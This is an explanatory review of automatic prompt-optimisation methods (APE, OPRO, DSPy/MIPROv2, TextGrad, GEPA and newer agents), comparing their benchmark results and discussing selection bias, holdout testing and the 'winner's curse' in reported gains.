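Two of these searches produced well-known alternatives to "Let's think step by step". Zhou and colleagues had text-davinci-002 solve problems with the original sentence and kept only the solutions that reached the right answer. APE then searched for a sentence starting with "Let's" that made those solutions most probable. The highest-scoring sentence was "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ...". It raised the model's accuracy by 3.3 points on MultiArith, to 82.0%, and by 2.3 points on GSM8K. The scoring probably favoured sentences similar to the original, because the solutions had been generated with it.

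The best-known prompt OPRO found is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With this at the start of its answer, PaLM 2-L scored 80.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with no instruction. The prompt also helped the model on MultiArith (95.3% against 85.7%) and on AQuA's algebra questions (54.3% against 44.9%).

The other results from the same experiment make it hard to justify explaining why a deep breath would help a language model. A different proposer found "Break this down", which scored 79.9%, a difference of about four of the 1,319 test questions from the deep-breath instruction. Yang and colleagues also list the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models, so the top figures are slightly inflated.

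Small changes in wording had large effects on PaLM 2-L. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%, even though it adds "step by step", which works so well in the original sentence. This version of PaLM 2-L had not been trained to follow instructions and only continued the text, so an opening phrase may have had an unusually strong influence on its output.

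The gains were much smaller on text-bison, a related model with such training. "Let's think step by step" scored 64.4% there. Searches with four different proposers found instructions that scored 68.5%, 66.5%, 64.4% and 62.7%. The best was "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:", which closely resembles "Let's think step by step".

### Do the phrases work on other models?

Yang and colleagues tried APE's sentence on both Google models. These are the GSM8K results, together with the original ones from Zhou and colleagues:

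| Target model | "Let's think step by step" | APE's longer sentence |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 40.7% | 43.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 71.8% | 58.8% |
| text-bison | 64.4% | 65.6% |

The sentence that scored highest on text-davinci-002 lost 13 points on PaLM 2-L. However, Fernando and colleagues report 77.9% for the APE prompt on PaLM 2-L, 19 points more than Yang and colleagues measured. Differences in model version, sentence position or answer extraction could explain the gap. The gap also makes PromptBreeder's lead over OPRO (83.9% to 80.2%) hard to interpret, since the two figures come from different teams' tests.

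The search method itself may not carry over to weaker models. Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, ran OPRO on GSM8K with each model as both proposer and target:

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | Same, with two exemplars | OPRO's best instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.3% | 24.9% | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 38.1% | 32.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.8% | 37.2% | 31.2% |
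| Llama 2 70B | 39.4% | 48.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3% | 69.7% | 76.9% |

OPRO's instructions scored lower than the plain sentence on three of the four smaller models. For both Llama 2 70B and Llama 2 7B, it selected "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with word problems. For Gemini Pro, it produced a long sentence about solving grade-school mathematics with great precision.

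Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models are poor optimisers. That is plausible, but they changed the model in both roles at once, so their results don't show which role caused the failure. Stronger proposers also don't always get better results. In the OPRO tests with PaLM 2-L as the target, GPT-4 got the lowest result of any proposer, 74.5%. Zhou and colleagues found that smaller proposers wrote good instructions less often, but still wrote some if they produced enough candidates.

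The wording of the request to the proposer also affected the results. With Llama 2 13B, four versions of that request led to final scores of 10.4%, 17.6%, 22.8% and 31.2%. Automating the search therefore still left some of the work to be done by hand, in writing the request for prompts instead of the prompt itself.

One precaution against these failures is to include "Let's think step by step" in the starting set. A search that keeps the best scorer will then return a different prompt only if it did better on the validation questions. In one of OPRO's tests on PaLM 2-L, starting from that sentence gave better results throughout than starting from "Let's solve the problem" or from nothing.

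### Searches on newer models

By 2026, prompt optimisation had little left to gain on the easy mathematics sets behind these phrases. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) examined the changes that three optimisers made to prompts for five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy on the paper's mathematics sets, GSM8K and MultiArith, was already 97% before optimisation. Gong and Wen report that prompts that improve results on one benchmark often fail to help on another, and that this problem persists across models.

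They also looked for kinds of edit that reliably help. Of 60 combinations of edit and task, only two showed an association that held up after correcting for the number of comparisons. Both involved tasks that apply a series of operations, such as joining the last letters of words. On these tasks, edits that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a gain of about 6 points, and edits that added redundant material were associated with a loss of about 6. Optimisers often make several changes at once, so these associations don't prove that either kind of edit caused the difference.

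A search can also fail because its rules exclude the most useful change. Krazius and colleagues tested an optimiser that rewrites prompts after reading errors, using GPT-4o-mini as both proposer and target. Over six datasets, the rewritten prompts averaged 74.0% to 74.3%, compared with 74.5% for the plain prompt. As in their other tests, the prompts asked for only the answer. The proposer had to preserve this output format, which probably prevented it from asking for written steps.

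*p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for why results vary by task. They trained a proposer to write better prompts for Qwen3 4B. The search steadily improved instruction-following on IFBench but made no progress on the 30 AIME problems from 2024. On IFBench, the choice of prompt affected the score much more than random variation between responses did. On AIME, random variation had the larger effect, so good prompts were hard to distinguish from bad ones.

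Adding more questions can make this worse. Suppose prompt A solves one problem 80% of the time and another 20%, while prompt B does the reverse. They differ by 60 points on each problem, but both average 50% over the pair. Gao and colleagues therefore searched on two AIME problems, chosen because the score depended strongly on the prompt. The prompt they found improved results on other reasoning benchmarks, although a search on two problems could have produced one that suited only those. It also helped Qwen3 30B, a larger model from the same family that was not used in the search.

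## Searching by reading failures, and prompts for multi-step programs

A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information per rollout. If a prompt already succeeds nine times out of ten, the score carries less than half a bit on average. The record of a rollout may contain thousands of words of reasoning, search queries, search results and error messages, and an optimiser that only compares scores uses none of it.

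Suppose a program has to find the total population of the region around a small parish. It retrieves an article about the parish, searches for the parish again, and answers with the parish's population. It scores 0, but it would also have scored 0 for misreading a number, so the score doesn't show that the second search should have been for the region. Anyone who reads the record of the program's steps can see this, and a capable language model probably can too.

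*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes execution traces from evaluation traces. An execution trace records what the models wrote and what their tools returned. An evaluation trace is the text that the scoring software produces while computing a score, such as a compiler's error message before a faulty program gets 0. ProTeGi had already shown a model some wrong answers, but it was tuning a single prompt. Traces matter more when a system calls a model several times, because the mistake could be in any of the calls.

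### Programs with several prompts

*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) gives a short example of such a program. One prompt has the model write a search query based on the question and any passages found so far. Software runs the search and adds the results to those passages. After two rounds, a second prompt has the model write the answer, so the program uses two prompts and makes three model calls per question.

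Tuning a multi-step program, such as one that writes search queries and then answers a question, is harder than tuning one prompt. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) give two reasons in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. The first, the proposal problem, is that there are many more combinations to try, since 50 candidates for each of two prompts make 2,500 possible programs. The second, the credit assignment problem, is that people usually have right answers only for the final output, not for the search queries, so it is unclear which prompt caused a failure. A better query may not raise the score until the answer prompt improves as well.

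DSPy is a Python framework for writing these programs without writing the prompts by hand. The programmer declares the inputs and outputs of each call, for example "context, question -> search_query", and DSPy turns the declaration into a prompt. Switching a call from the Predict module to the ChainOfThought module adds a field for step-by-step reasoning before the output. An optimiser can then change the instructions and exemplars in each prompt, much as training changes a model's weights.

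The simplest DSPy optimisers only collect exemplars:

1. Run the program on training questions.
2. Keep the runs whose final answer is right.
3. Save the input and output of every call in those runs as an exemplar for that call's prompt.
4. Try random selections of these exemplars on validation questions and keep the best selection.

This is called bootstrapping. One right answer supplies exemplars for both prompts, even though nobody has written an example search query. Some of these exemplars can be bad, since a program sometimes reaches the right answer despite a poor query.

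Khattab and colleagues tested the search program on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two Wikipedia articles. GPT-3.5 answered 39.6% correctly with bootstrapped exemplars, compared with 31.2% with randomly chosen questions and answers. On GSM8K, bootstrapped exemplars did as well as solutions written by people (72.9% against 72.4%).

Bootstrapping helped even a GSM8K program that had no field for reasoning. Two rounds raised accuracy from 24.0% to 64.7% on the 300 development problems. The scoring rule read only the last number in the answer, so responses that put their working in the answer field passed and became chain-of-thought exemplars.

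### MIPROv2: searching over combinations

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues added instructions to the search. Their optimiser, MIPRO, is the basis of MIPROv2, the version in wide use:

1. Bootstrap several sets of exemplars for each prompt.
2. Have a proposer model write several instructions for each prompt. It sees a summary of the data, a summary of the program's code and some successful runs.
3. Choose one instruction and one exemplar set for every prompt, run the resulting program on a small random batch of questions and record the score. Repeat many times.
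4. At intervals, test the combination with the best average so far on the full set of questions. Return the best of those tested in full.

The "heavy" setting of MIPROv2 produces 18 instructions and 18 exemplar sets per prompt. A program with two prompts then has (18 × 18)², or 104,976, possible versions. Bayesian optimisation picks the few that are worth trying. It divides the combinations tried so far into high scorers and the rest, then favours choices with a high value of

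frequency among the high scorers / frequency among the rest

If instruction 7 appears in 4 of 10 high-scoring combinations and in 3 of 30 others, its ratio is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, so the search will try it more often. Each small batch gives a noisy score, but evidence about instruction 7 builds up over all the combinations that include it. MIPRO also models choices jointly, so it can detect when an instruction works well only with certain exemplars.

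Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested seven programs with Llama 3 8B as the target model. These are four of the results, averaged over five runs. The HoVer task is to find the articles needed to check a claim.

| What the optimiser could change | HotpotQA | HotpotQA with format rules | HoVer | Heart disease diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.1 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Instructions | 36.8 | 14.6 | 33.1 | 25.8 |
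| Exemplars | 45.8 | 10.4 | 37.2 | 79.2 |
| Both (MIPRO) | 46.4 | 23.3 | 39.0 | 74.2 |

Exemplars usually accounted for most of the improvement. Instructions mattered more in the second column, where the required format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place, because a few exemplars can't cover every rule. MIPRO had the highest average on five of the seven programs, although its lead on ordinary HotpotQA was not significant.

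The search's main weakness is that it generates no new instructions after step 2, so it can find the best of the 18 but can't use their failures to generate another.

### TextGrad: passing criticism backwards

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, extend ProTeGi's written criticism from one prompt to a chain of calls. In the smallest case, a model answers a question and a second call evaluates the answer. TextGrad then works backwards:

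feedback on answer = critic(answer, evaluation)

feedback on prompt = critic(prompt, answer, feedback on answer)

new prompt = editor(prompt, feedback on prompt)

The critic and the editor are both calls to a language model. In a longer program, the criticism works backward through each earlier call. For the parish question, the critic might first write that the answer should cover the whole region, then that the passages didn't mention the region, and finally that the query prompt should ask for the larger place. If several later calls use the same text, TextGrad gathers the criticism from all of them.

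The scheme imitates backpropagation, which computes a neural network's gradients layer by layer. As in ProTeGi, the criticism is a model's guess. Here, a wrong diagnosis at the last call also misdirects the criticism of every earlier call.

In the main test of prompts, GPT-4o criticised and rewrote prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4o received three training examples in each of 12 rounds, and the program kept a new prompt only if it did better on validation questions.

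| Task | Starting prompt | DSPy, eight exemplars | TextGrad, instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 77.8% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| Sorting words | 76.7% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| GSM8K | 72.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

The starting prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning. On GSM8K, the new prompt also told the model to restate the problem, explain each calculation and check its work. Adding DSPy's exemplars to the new prompt raised the score only to 82.1%, so the two methods seem to fix largely the same failures.

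All three tasks used a single prompt, so the results are not evidence that criticism stays accurate over several calls. Some of the gain may also come from GPT-4o being better at the tasks than GPT-3.5.

### GEPA, step by step

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines reading traces with keeping a pool of candidates, each a complete set of prompts for the program. The developer supplies the program, the tasks, and a function that returns written feedback along with each score. For HotpotQA, the feedback lists the relevant articles the program has not yet found. For IFBench, it lists the requirements the response met and those it broke.

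GEPA divides the tasks into a feedback set, whose traces the proposer model can read, and a validation set, which it uses only for scores. The pool begins with the original program, and the search repeats these steps:

1. Sample a parent from the candidates that do best on at least one validation task.
2. Run the parent on three tasks from the feedback set, recording every call, tool result, score and piece of feedback.
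3. Select one of the program's prompts, taking them in turn, and show the proposer that prompt with its traces and feedback. The proposer reflects on what went wrong. It also looks for facts about the task and strategies worth keeping.
4. Have the proposer rewrite that one prompt and leave the others as they are.
5. Run the new version on the same three tasks, and discard it if the score has not improved.
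6. If the score has improved, run the new version on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

GEPA occasionally merges two candidates instead of rewriting one. When the rollouts run out, it returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set.

The test on three tasks saves many rollouts. With 300 validation tasks, a rewrite that fails the test uses 6 rollouts and one that passes uses 306. On HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B, GEPA called the proposer 64 times and used 6,871 rollouts, which works out to about 20 rewrites that passed. Nearly all the rollouts were for validation, and only a few hundred produced traces for the proposer to read.

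The original prompt for the second search in a HotpotQA program was one line asking for a query based on the question and a summary of the first article. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 mini fills most of a page. It explains that the first search often covers only one of the things the question is about, and that the second should look for a connected or broader one. The parish example comes from this prompt, which suggests the query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". Most of the added text is knowledge about this particular task, with very little general advice on how to reason.

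### The Pareto rule and merging

If a search always rewrites the top scorer, it can spend its whole budget on small variations of one idea. GEPA keeps more variety by looking at tasks one at a time. Suppose three candidates have these results, where 1 is a right answer:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |

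A and C tie for best on task 1, A is best on task 2 and B is best on task 3. GEPA removes C because A does at least as well on every task and better on one. It then samples a parent from the remaining candidates, called the Pareto set, in proportion to the number of tasks each one leads, so it picks A with probability 2/3 and B with 1/3. B and C have the same average, but B does better than A on task 3, so its prompts may contain a lesson worth building on.

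When scores are fractions, a candidate that comes a close second on every task can have the highest average, but the rule never selects it as a parent. GEPA can still return it at the end, since the final choice depends on the average.

Agrawal and colleagues compared ways of choosing the parent on four tasks with Qwen3 8B. Always taking the top scorer raised the average by 6.1 points over the original program, keeping the best four raised it by 5.1, and the Pareto rule raised it by 12.4. Compared with always taking the top scorer, the Pareto rule accounts for about half of GEPA's gain.

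Merging combines candidates that have improved different parts of the program. Suppose A and B both descend from the original, A with a better answer prompt and B with a better query prompt. The merged program takes the answer prompt from A and the query prompt from B. If both have changed the same prompt, GEPA takes the version from the higher-scoring candidate. Merging raised the average score from 65.2 to 66.4 with GPT-4.1 mini but lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4 with Qwen3 8B, mostly because the IFBench score fell by ten points. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the merges came at the wrong time for the smaller model, but they did not test this.

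### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared the two prompt optimisers with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used to train R1. They gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts per task on Qwen3 8B. One of the tasks, PUPA, involves getting help from an outside model without revealing personal details to it.

| Task | Original | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
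|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks and lost by six points on the other, AIME. In the version published at a 2026 conference, Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA led by 6 points on average and 19 at most. Its lead on LiveBench-Math was less than one question out of about 123.

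The paper's best-known figure, "up to 35x fewer rollouts", comes from IFBench, where GEPA reached its best prompt after 678 rollouts. This figure counts only the rollouts up to that point, when nobody could yet know that the search wouldn't find a better prompt. The complete runs used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

GRPO could not run on GPT-4.1 mini because the model's weights are closed. MIPROv2 raised the model's average score from 53.0 to 58.7, TextGrad raised it to 59.1 and GEPA to 65.2, using similar numbers of rollouts. The six GEPA searches cost $86 in total. The prompts that GEPA had found for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average, to 62.0. About half of that gain came from HotpotQA, where knowing how to plan the second search presumably helps any model.

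The results are good evidence that prompt search learns faster than reinforcement learning when rollouts are limited, but they don't settle which method would end up ahead with many more rollouts, or on a model bigger than 8 billion parameters. GRPO raised the HotpotQA score by only one point, which suggests that it had barely begun to learn the task. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Their main GRPO runs also trained only a small set of added weights, although a test on HoVer that trained all the weights showed a similar gap.

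GEPA also had more information than GRPO. On HotpotQA, its feedback listed the missing articles, whereas GRPO received only a number. GEPA is designed to use such detailed feedback, but a developer who can't provide it should expect a smaller gain.

Another experiment shows how literally an optimiser follows its score. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA searched for prompts that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems without contradicting the task. It found a prompt with added trivia about honey and dolphins that lowered accuracy from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer, so much of the drop was probably due to formatting errors rather than worse mathematics.

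### The same tasks without reflection or evolution

Like APE, GEPA proposes many prompts and selects among them, but it adds reflection, the Pareto rule and merging. Chen removed these additions to test how much they contribute. In the remaining loop, the proposer writes prompts from a few random training examples, and software keeps the one that scores best on a fixed sample of 15 to 50 validation tasks. The proposer's input never includes failed runs or earlier prompts.

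These are the results with GPT-4.1 mini as both proposer and target:

| Task | Original | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Plain loop | GEPA's rollouts | Plain loop's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 3,593 | 620 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 83.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 2,426 | 920 |
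| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 1,839 | 320 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 57.3 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 1,839 | 620 |
| Average | 50.2 | 56.9 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

The plain loop and GEPA happened to have the same average, 61.14%, because their leads on different tasks cancelled out. The plain loop was ahead on three tasks, and GEPA was ahead by 6.0 points on HotpotQA and 4.7 on LiveBench-Math. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA's average was slightly higher, at 62.5% against 62.1%.

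The tie also depends on which HoVer run is counted. The plain loop first scored 45.7% there with 620 rollouts, four points behind GEPA. Chen judged this budget too small and reported a second run with 7,068 rollouts. With the first result, the plain loop would have averaged 59.6% from about 690 rollouts per task, still a strong result for a sixth of GEPA's budget.

More rollouts closed most of the gap on HotpotQA too. With 6,120 rollouts, the plain loop reached 63.7% on GPT-4.1 mini, within four questions of GEPA on the 300-question test set, but Qwen3 8B did not improve with more rollouts. On LiveBench-Math, extra rollouts raised the validation score but lowered accuracy on new questions.

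GEPA's advantage on HotpotQA may come from traces, which can show whether the query or the answer went wrong. The LiveBench-Math program has only one prompt, so GEPA's advantage there must have another explanation. Reflection may have taught the model something about mathematics, or the Pareto rule may have helped. Chen removed all the additions together, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

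The plain loop's shorter prompts may have helped it where it won. On PUPA, its prompt for hiding personal details states one general rule in 742 characters. GEPA's prompts for the task are up to 6,074 characters long and include exceptions, learned from particular runs, that did not suit the test questions.

Chen ran each comparison with a single random seed, and the budgets were unequal on every task except HoVer. The figures also differ a lot from those of Agrawal and colleagues, who found that MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3 8B's AIME score from 27.3% to 20.0%. In Chen's runs, MIPROv2 raised the score from 47.3% to 58.0%. Differences of a few points on one task therefore deserve little weight. GEPA beat MIPROv2 on average in both studies and on both models, so that result looks fairly solid. It is much less clear whether GEPA is worth its extra complexity over a plain loop. A developer can find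 out cheaply by running the plain loop first, which cost an average of $7.70 per task in Chen's runs, compared with $11.34 for GEPA.

### Newer methods

GEPA's proposer is given three runs at a time, so it may add a separate rule for each failure even when several have the same cause. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead collects all the training errors and has a model sort them into three to seven patterns. The model then writes candidate prompts in four ways: fixing the causes, tightening the text without lengthening it, removing harmful rules, and adding missing facts.

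To choose among the candidates, ESPO draws 20 random resamples of its 30 validation examples and picks the candidate that ranks first most often. This favours prompts whose lead doesn't depend on one or two examples, but it can't make up for having only 30 examples.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the target, ESPO averaged 74.7% over seven tasks, compared with 70.9% for GEPA, and ESPO's prompts were 47% shorter. However, every search started from a deliberately bad prompt. The one for PUPA told the model to refuse to answer. The test therefore measures recovery from a bad start more than improvement of a sensible prompt. Limiting the length of GEPA's prompts made them 38% shorter and left average accuracy unchanged, although accuracy on HotpotQA fell by four points. Much of what GEPA adds to a prompt may therefore be unnecessary.

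Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, drop the fixed procedure. Their system, ReASearch, gives a language model tools for running the target on chosen examples, testing a prompt on the validation set and analysing the results in Python. The model decides what to try next, when to go back to an earlier prompt and when to recheck a promising score. It keeps a file of lessons as it works. At the end, it reviews the whole history and chooses or writes the final prompt, which may not be the one with the highest validation score.

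Both ReASearch and GEPA used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the prompts, with equal numbers of calls to the target model. Over three runs, the averages were:

| Task | Target model | Original | GEPA | ReASearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | GPT-4.1 mini | 46.0% | 50.7% | 52.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 82.1% | 83.4% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 63.0% | 65.8% | 67.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5 | 35.6% | 42.2% | 53.3% |

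ReASearch leads by less than two points on the first three tasks and by 11 points on Terminal-Bench, where the target model has to complete software jobs on a command line. Those runs leave long records and can go wrong in many places, so a model that can search the records with its own code has more to find. The methods made equal numbers of calls to the target model, but ReASearch's agent could also spend many turns analysing the results between calls, so the total effort may not have been equal.

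## Testing whether a searched prompt is better than the plain one

A searched prompt's validation score is nearly always too high, because the search selects for luck as well as quality. A fair comparison with the plain prompt therefore needs questions that the search didn't use.

### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose a search produces 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each one on its own 20 questions. A typical prompt gets 14 right, but about one in nine gets 17 or more. The best score averages 88% and reaches 90% or higher in about half of such searches. A developer who compares this average with the plain prompt's 70% sees an 18-point gain, even though the chosen prompt is no more accurate than the plain one.

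A quick approximation is

expected best score ≈ p + κ × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true accuracy, n is the number of questions per prompt, and κ depends on the number of candidates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give κ as 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. For 20 it is 1.87, so the formula gives 0.70 + 1.87 × 0.102, or 89%, slightly above the exact figure. With 100 questions per prompt, the winner's expected score falls to about 78%, and with 400 to about 74%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. Trying more candidates makes it worse only slowly, since κ is still just 2.5 for 100 prompts.

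Most optimisers give every candidate the same questions, which helps. An easy set of questions then flatters the plain prompt as much as the others, and the effect cancels out in the comparison. Only questions that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If these make up a share q of the questions and the true gain is Δ, the standard error of the measured gain is

√((q − Δ²) / n)

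Suppose any two of the 20 prompts disagree in this way on 10% of questions, which is within the range Hu and Tang observed. If all the prompts are tested on the same 20 questions, luck alone puts the top-scoring candidate about 9 points ahead of an equally good plain prompt, half the lead it would produce if each prompt had separate questions. If the prompts' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 42% of questions, and sharing questions would bring no benefit.

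A holdout set removes the bias. The winner's expected score on new questions is 70%, whatever it scored in the search. The result is still noisy, and could easily be 65% or 75% on 100 questions. Reusing the holdout set weakens the protection, because a developer who tries five winners on it and reports the highest score is now using it to search. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the separation matters even though choosing a prompt trains no weights. Choosing and reporting on the same data is enough to bias the estimate.

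Searching can still find a better prompt if the candidates really differ. The share of a candidate's lead that is real, on average, is

s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the spread of true accuracy among the candidates and e is the random error in their scores. If s is 3 points and e is 5, about a quarter of the lead is real, so a candidate 8 points above the average is probably about 2 points better. With very few examples, the choice can even do harm. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) put the chance at about 27% that selecting a prompt this way would lower accuracy by around 13% compared with an average prompt.

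### Reported gains and real gains

Hu and Tang measured this effect in GEPA, with Qwen3.5 4B as the target model. They gave GEPA 16 validation questions and tested the resulting prompts on 600 held-out ones. The TREC task is to classify questions, and the Banking77 task is to classify bank customers' messages.

| Starting prompt | Task | Gain on 16 validation questions | Gain on 600 held-out questions |
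|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Plain | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Plain | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Already optimised | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Already optimised | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |

The second search on TREC shows the danger best. The validation score promised another 25 points, and almost none of it was real.

With 256 validation questions, the two gains from a plain start differed by at most 3 points. The larger set didn't improve GEPA's prompts, because each full validation pass used so much of the budget that GEPA found only three candidates in 1,000 calls. It did help MIPROv2, which works from a fixed list of instructions. MIPROv2's real gain on TREC was 11.4 points with 256 questions and 5.8 with 16.

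Hu and Tang also tried making the search more cautious, for example by requiring a statistical test before accepting a new prompt. Over whole runs, none of these rules reliably beat accepting whichever prompt scored higher, and some gave up most of the available gain. Scoring the first and latest prompts on 64 questions that the search never used was more useful. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a gain of two or three points.

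Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, ran a more thorough test than most. They used GEPA to improve two prompts in a system that searches documents and writes reports with citations. The search used 24 training and 24 validation tasks, and the holdout set had 500 tasks on topics that appeared in neither. On a scale from 0 to 1, the winning prompt gained 0.202 on validation and 0.079 on the holdout set, so the validation gain was 2.6 times as large. Two more searches with different random seeds gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the holdout set, so the improvement is real.

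Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers. Lumer and colleagues argue that the list didn't help, because the prompt gained only 0.090 even on the training questions. With 24 questions, that figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.13, so it is weak evidence. A simpler argument is that the validation tasks shared no topics with the training tasks, so memorised answers could hardly have raised the validation score. The gap more likely came from luck in choosing among candidates on 24 tasks.

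Lumer and colleagues then deleted the memorised material and kept only the general rules, such as putting the answer first and giving each claim its own citation. On 100 tasks, these rules recovered 0.047 of the 0.083 total gain. They present the rules as a hand-written baseline that lets a developer skip the search. But the rules came out of the search, so it is unclear whether a person would have thought of them, and the 0.047 gain was not statistically significant.

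### Is prompt optimisation a coin flip?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, tested six optimisers on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each optimiser tried about 100 candidates on 20 training questions, and a separate set of 100 questions tested the winner. They repeated every combination three times, for 72 runs in all. The first row below gives the plain prompt's average test score, and the other rows give the average change in points with each optimiser's prompts:

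| Prompt | Feedback-Bench | HelpSteer2 | WildBench | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (score) | 82.4 | 68.0 | 68.9 | 76.0 |
| APE | −0.1 | +1.3 | −0.9 | +0.6 |
| OPRO | −1.0 | +5.8 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| EvoPrompt | −0.4 | +6.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| PromptBreeder | +1.1 | +6.6 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| DSPy-style exemplars | −0.5 | +1.8 | −3.8 | +0.2 |
| PROSE (their own method) | −0.3 | +6.4 | +0.7 | −0.1 |

In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt scored below the plain one, which explains the paper's title. But success depended on the task. On HelpSteer2, all six averages beat the plain prompt, while the optimisers gained nothing on the other three tasks. If none of the 35 failed runs came from HelpSteer2, then 35 of the 54 runs on the other tasks failed (65%). The paper's conclusion mistakenly attributes the 49% to those three tasks alone, but the figure covers all four. Most of the losses were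 also small, with an average change of −0.2 points on Feedback-Bench and XSum and −0.8 on WildBench.

HelpSteer2 is different because it requires the model to assess a response against a rubric and return the result as JSON. Haiku can do this, but by default it wrote ordinary prose. The three optimisers that gained more than 6 points all found prompts that asked for that format. The other three tasks accept free-form text, which Haiku already wrote well. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest looking for things a model "can but doesn't" do. Their explanation is plausible, but it is based on a single successful task. It is also unclear how much the search added, since a developer who knows that the output must be JSON can say so in the plain prompt.

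The result did not carry over to a second model, Amazon's Nova Lite. With that model, only one of the six methods beat the plain prompt on HelpSteer2, by 2.1 points, and four beat it on Feedback-Bench, by at most 1.5 points.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption behind MIPRO and TextGrad that the prompts in a two-step program need tuning together. They wrote ten prompts for each step and ran all 100 pairs on 30 questions, for three tasks and two models. The effect of one prompt never depended significantly on the other. Picking the best prompt for each step separately came within 3.3 points of the best pair in every case. With only 30 questions, the test could have missed a few pairs that work unusually well together, and it didn't cover programs with loops or a strict data format between steps. But for a simple two-step program, tuning one prompt at a time seems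 like a reasonable start.

### The two-point headroom test

Headroom is the gain that a better prompt could still bring. Zhang and colleagues propose checking for it before a long search by writing 10 to 20 candidate prompts and running them on 20 held-out questions. The search goes ahead only if the best candidate beats the plain prompt by more than 2 points. They estimate that the check takes ten minutes and costs $5.

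The threshold is far too low for so few questions. When answers are either right or wrong, one question out of 20 is worth 5 points, so a single lucky answer is enough to pass. By the calculation above, the best of 20 equally good prompts would beat the plain one by about 9 points. Graded scores, like those in this study, are less noisy, but luck would still produce a 2-point lead on average if two prompts' scores on the same question typically differed by about 7 points out of 100.

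Zhang and colleagues report that the test perfectly separated their one successful task from the other three. As evidence, they cite gains of 6.8 points for the successful task and 1.1, 0.7 and 0.6 for the others. They measured these gains on 100 test questions with three repeats, which is much more precise than the test they recommend.

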